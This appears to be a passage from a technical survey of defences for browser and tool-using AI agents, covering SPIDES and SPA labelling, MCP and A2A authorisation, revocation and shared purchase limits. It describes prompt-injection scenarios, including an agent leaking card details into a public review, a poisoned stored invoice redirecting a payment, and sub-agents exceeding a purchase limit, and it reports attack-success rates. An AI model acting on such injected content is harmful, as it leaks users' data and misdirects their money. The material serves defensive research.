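Agents that use a browser receive text with almost no information about its origin. A shop's page may contain the shop's text, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card details, all from one web address. Browsers limit how one site's code can interact with another site, but this can't stop an agent from copying the card details into a public review on the same site.

In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), website operators supply the labels. An operator marks parts of a page as trusted or untrusted and lists which sites may receive each private part. The user chooses which operators to trust, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. To apply the labels, the agent's software hides restricted text behind variables, as FIDES does, and asks the user to approve any click or form entry that would break its rules.

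Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever a model had read untrusted text, they let the attacker choose its output. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when data moves between sites. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The simulated user always approved the right requests.

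The labels in the test were also correct, because the researchers wrote both the sites and the labels. In practice, operators would have to label pages that change constantly. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as trusted and public, so an operator who forgot to label a private message would leave it unprotected.

Even with perfect labels, two gaps would remain for Mara's report. If her agent uses webmail in a browser, a label can permit the webmail site to receive the report, but it can't distinguish between Alice and Bob because the agent reaches both through that site. SPIDES also lets private data go to any site if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, so an agent that copied salaries into an email by mistake would pass this check. It would also pass Microsoft's example policy for chat messages.

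### Stored memory

The attack on ChatGPT's memory worked because the app saved an outsider's text without recording that it was untrusted. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar danger. On Monday an agent saves the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. When the user makes a new request, the planner reads the descriptions of stored results, but not their values, and writes a complete plan. SPA checks the labels throughout the plan before running any of it. If the plan uses a stored value, that value keeps its original label. An account number labelled untrusted on Monday is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, and a payment tool that requires trusted input can't use it.

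The same rule blocks payment of a genuine invoice, and the tests show how much this costs. Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into two to five successive requests and used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano:

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
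| Planner reads descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks nearly halved the amount of work completed. They had almost no measurable effect on security, because few attacks succeeded without them. Two of the attacks recorded as successful with the checks on were in runs where SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks only weakly test instructions that lie dormant in memory. Labelled memories were usable in the experiment, since later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

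### What the common protocols carry

These systems either control the software on the receiving side or keep the records themselves. Agents and tools from different companies would need a shared format for restrictions. The obvious places for it are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other.

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification. It works at the level of the connection, determining whether an agent may make requests to a protected tool server on a user's behalf. Under the 28 July 2026 version, the agent gets a short-lived token that is valid for only one server, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). A mail server that receives Mara's token can't use it to log in to the payroll server. But permission to call the mail server doesn't restrict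 what the agent may put in an email.

The rules differ for a tool server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the agent's software. Under the specification, such a server should take its credentials from its environment. If those credentials have all of Mara's rights, the tool has them too, which is another case of ambient authority.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that authorisation in MCP may span multiple systems and organisations. But clarifying which parties trust each other does not label the data they exchange. Zhou and Zhang describe both MCP's authorisation specification and A2A as standardising broad permissions and how endpoints identify themselves.

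Neither protocol appears to define a standard label for confidentiality or integrity. Developers can add their own, as GitHub's tool server does. Microsoft plans to propose labels for MCP, which would help developers at different companies use them with the same meaning. The company receiving the data would still have to enforce the labels, and the company sending it might need a contract to ensure this.

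The July version of the Model Context Protocol also removes sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to link one call to another now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. A rule that depends on earlier calls, such as a ban on outside mail after the agent reads the salary sheet, therefore can't rely on a session to link them. The agent's own software can keep the record instead. Servers can also link the calls through handles, but then the rule depends on the agent returning the right handle.

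### Revocation and shared limits

Suppose payroll removes Mara from the salary sheet's access list while her agent is working. The effect depends on how far the agent has got:

| Stage | Effect of removing access to the sheet |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the sheet | The system refuses to open it |
| The agent has written a summary | The summary remains, and only separate controls can limit its use |
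| The agent has asked the mail service to send the summary | The email still goes out unless the service can cancel it |
| Alice has received the summary | Nothing can recall the information |

Labels help at the second stage only if the software keeps them up to date. SPA restores the label it stored with a summary, so a later change to the sheet's access list would not change that label. GAAP instead stores the names of the items behind the summary and looks up their current permissions before each disclosure. If the user withdraws a permission, the change also applies to summaries the agent has already written. But the user sets GAAP's permissions, so payroll would have to rely on Mara to withdraw hers.

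Delegation complicates revocation, because several people may have authorised the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which records who delegated what to whom. If Mara and Tom have both authorised a reviewing agent and Mara withdraws her authorisation, VERA removes only hers, and the agent keeps its access through Tom's.

Limits on quantity can fail even when nobody withdraws permission. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent gives two sub-agents permission to buy one each. Each sub-agent's credential limits only its own purchases, so together they can buy two items.

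Agents that share a buying allowance need a shared record of it. Before an agent buys something, the software should check the allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't both take the last item allowed. If the request then times out, the agent may not know whether the purchase went through. The software should keep the reservation until the shop confirms the outcome, because releasing it earlier could allow a second purchase.

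When a request times out, conventional software repeats it with the same identification number so that the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change the order, split it or try another shop, and the numbers then no longer match. The shared record therefore has to track the user's original permission, however the agent tries again.

Unlike an extra purchase, which a shop can refund, a disclosure cannot be undone. If one sub-agent sends Alice the total labour cost and another sends her the total without the new engineer, she can work out the engineer's pay by subtraction, just as she could from the results of two database queries. To prevent this, the software would have to check each new figure against everything Alice has already received from any of the firm's agents.
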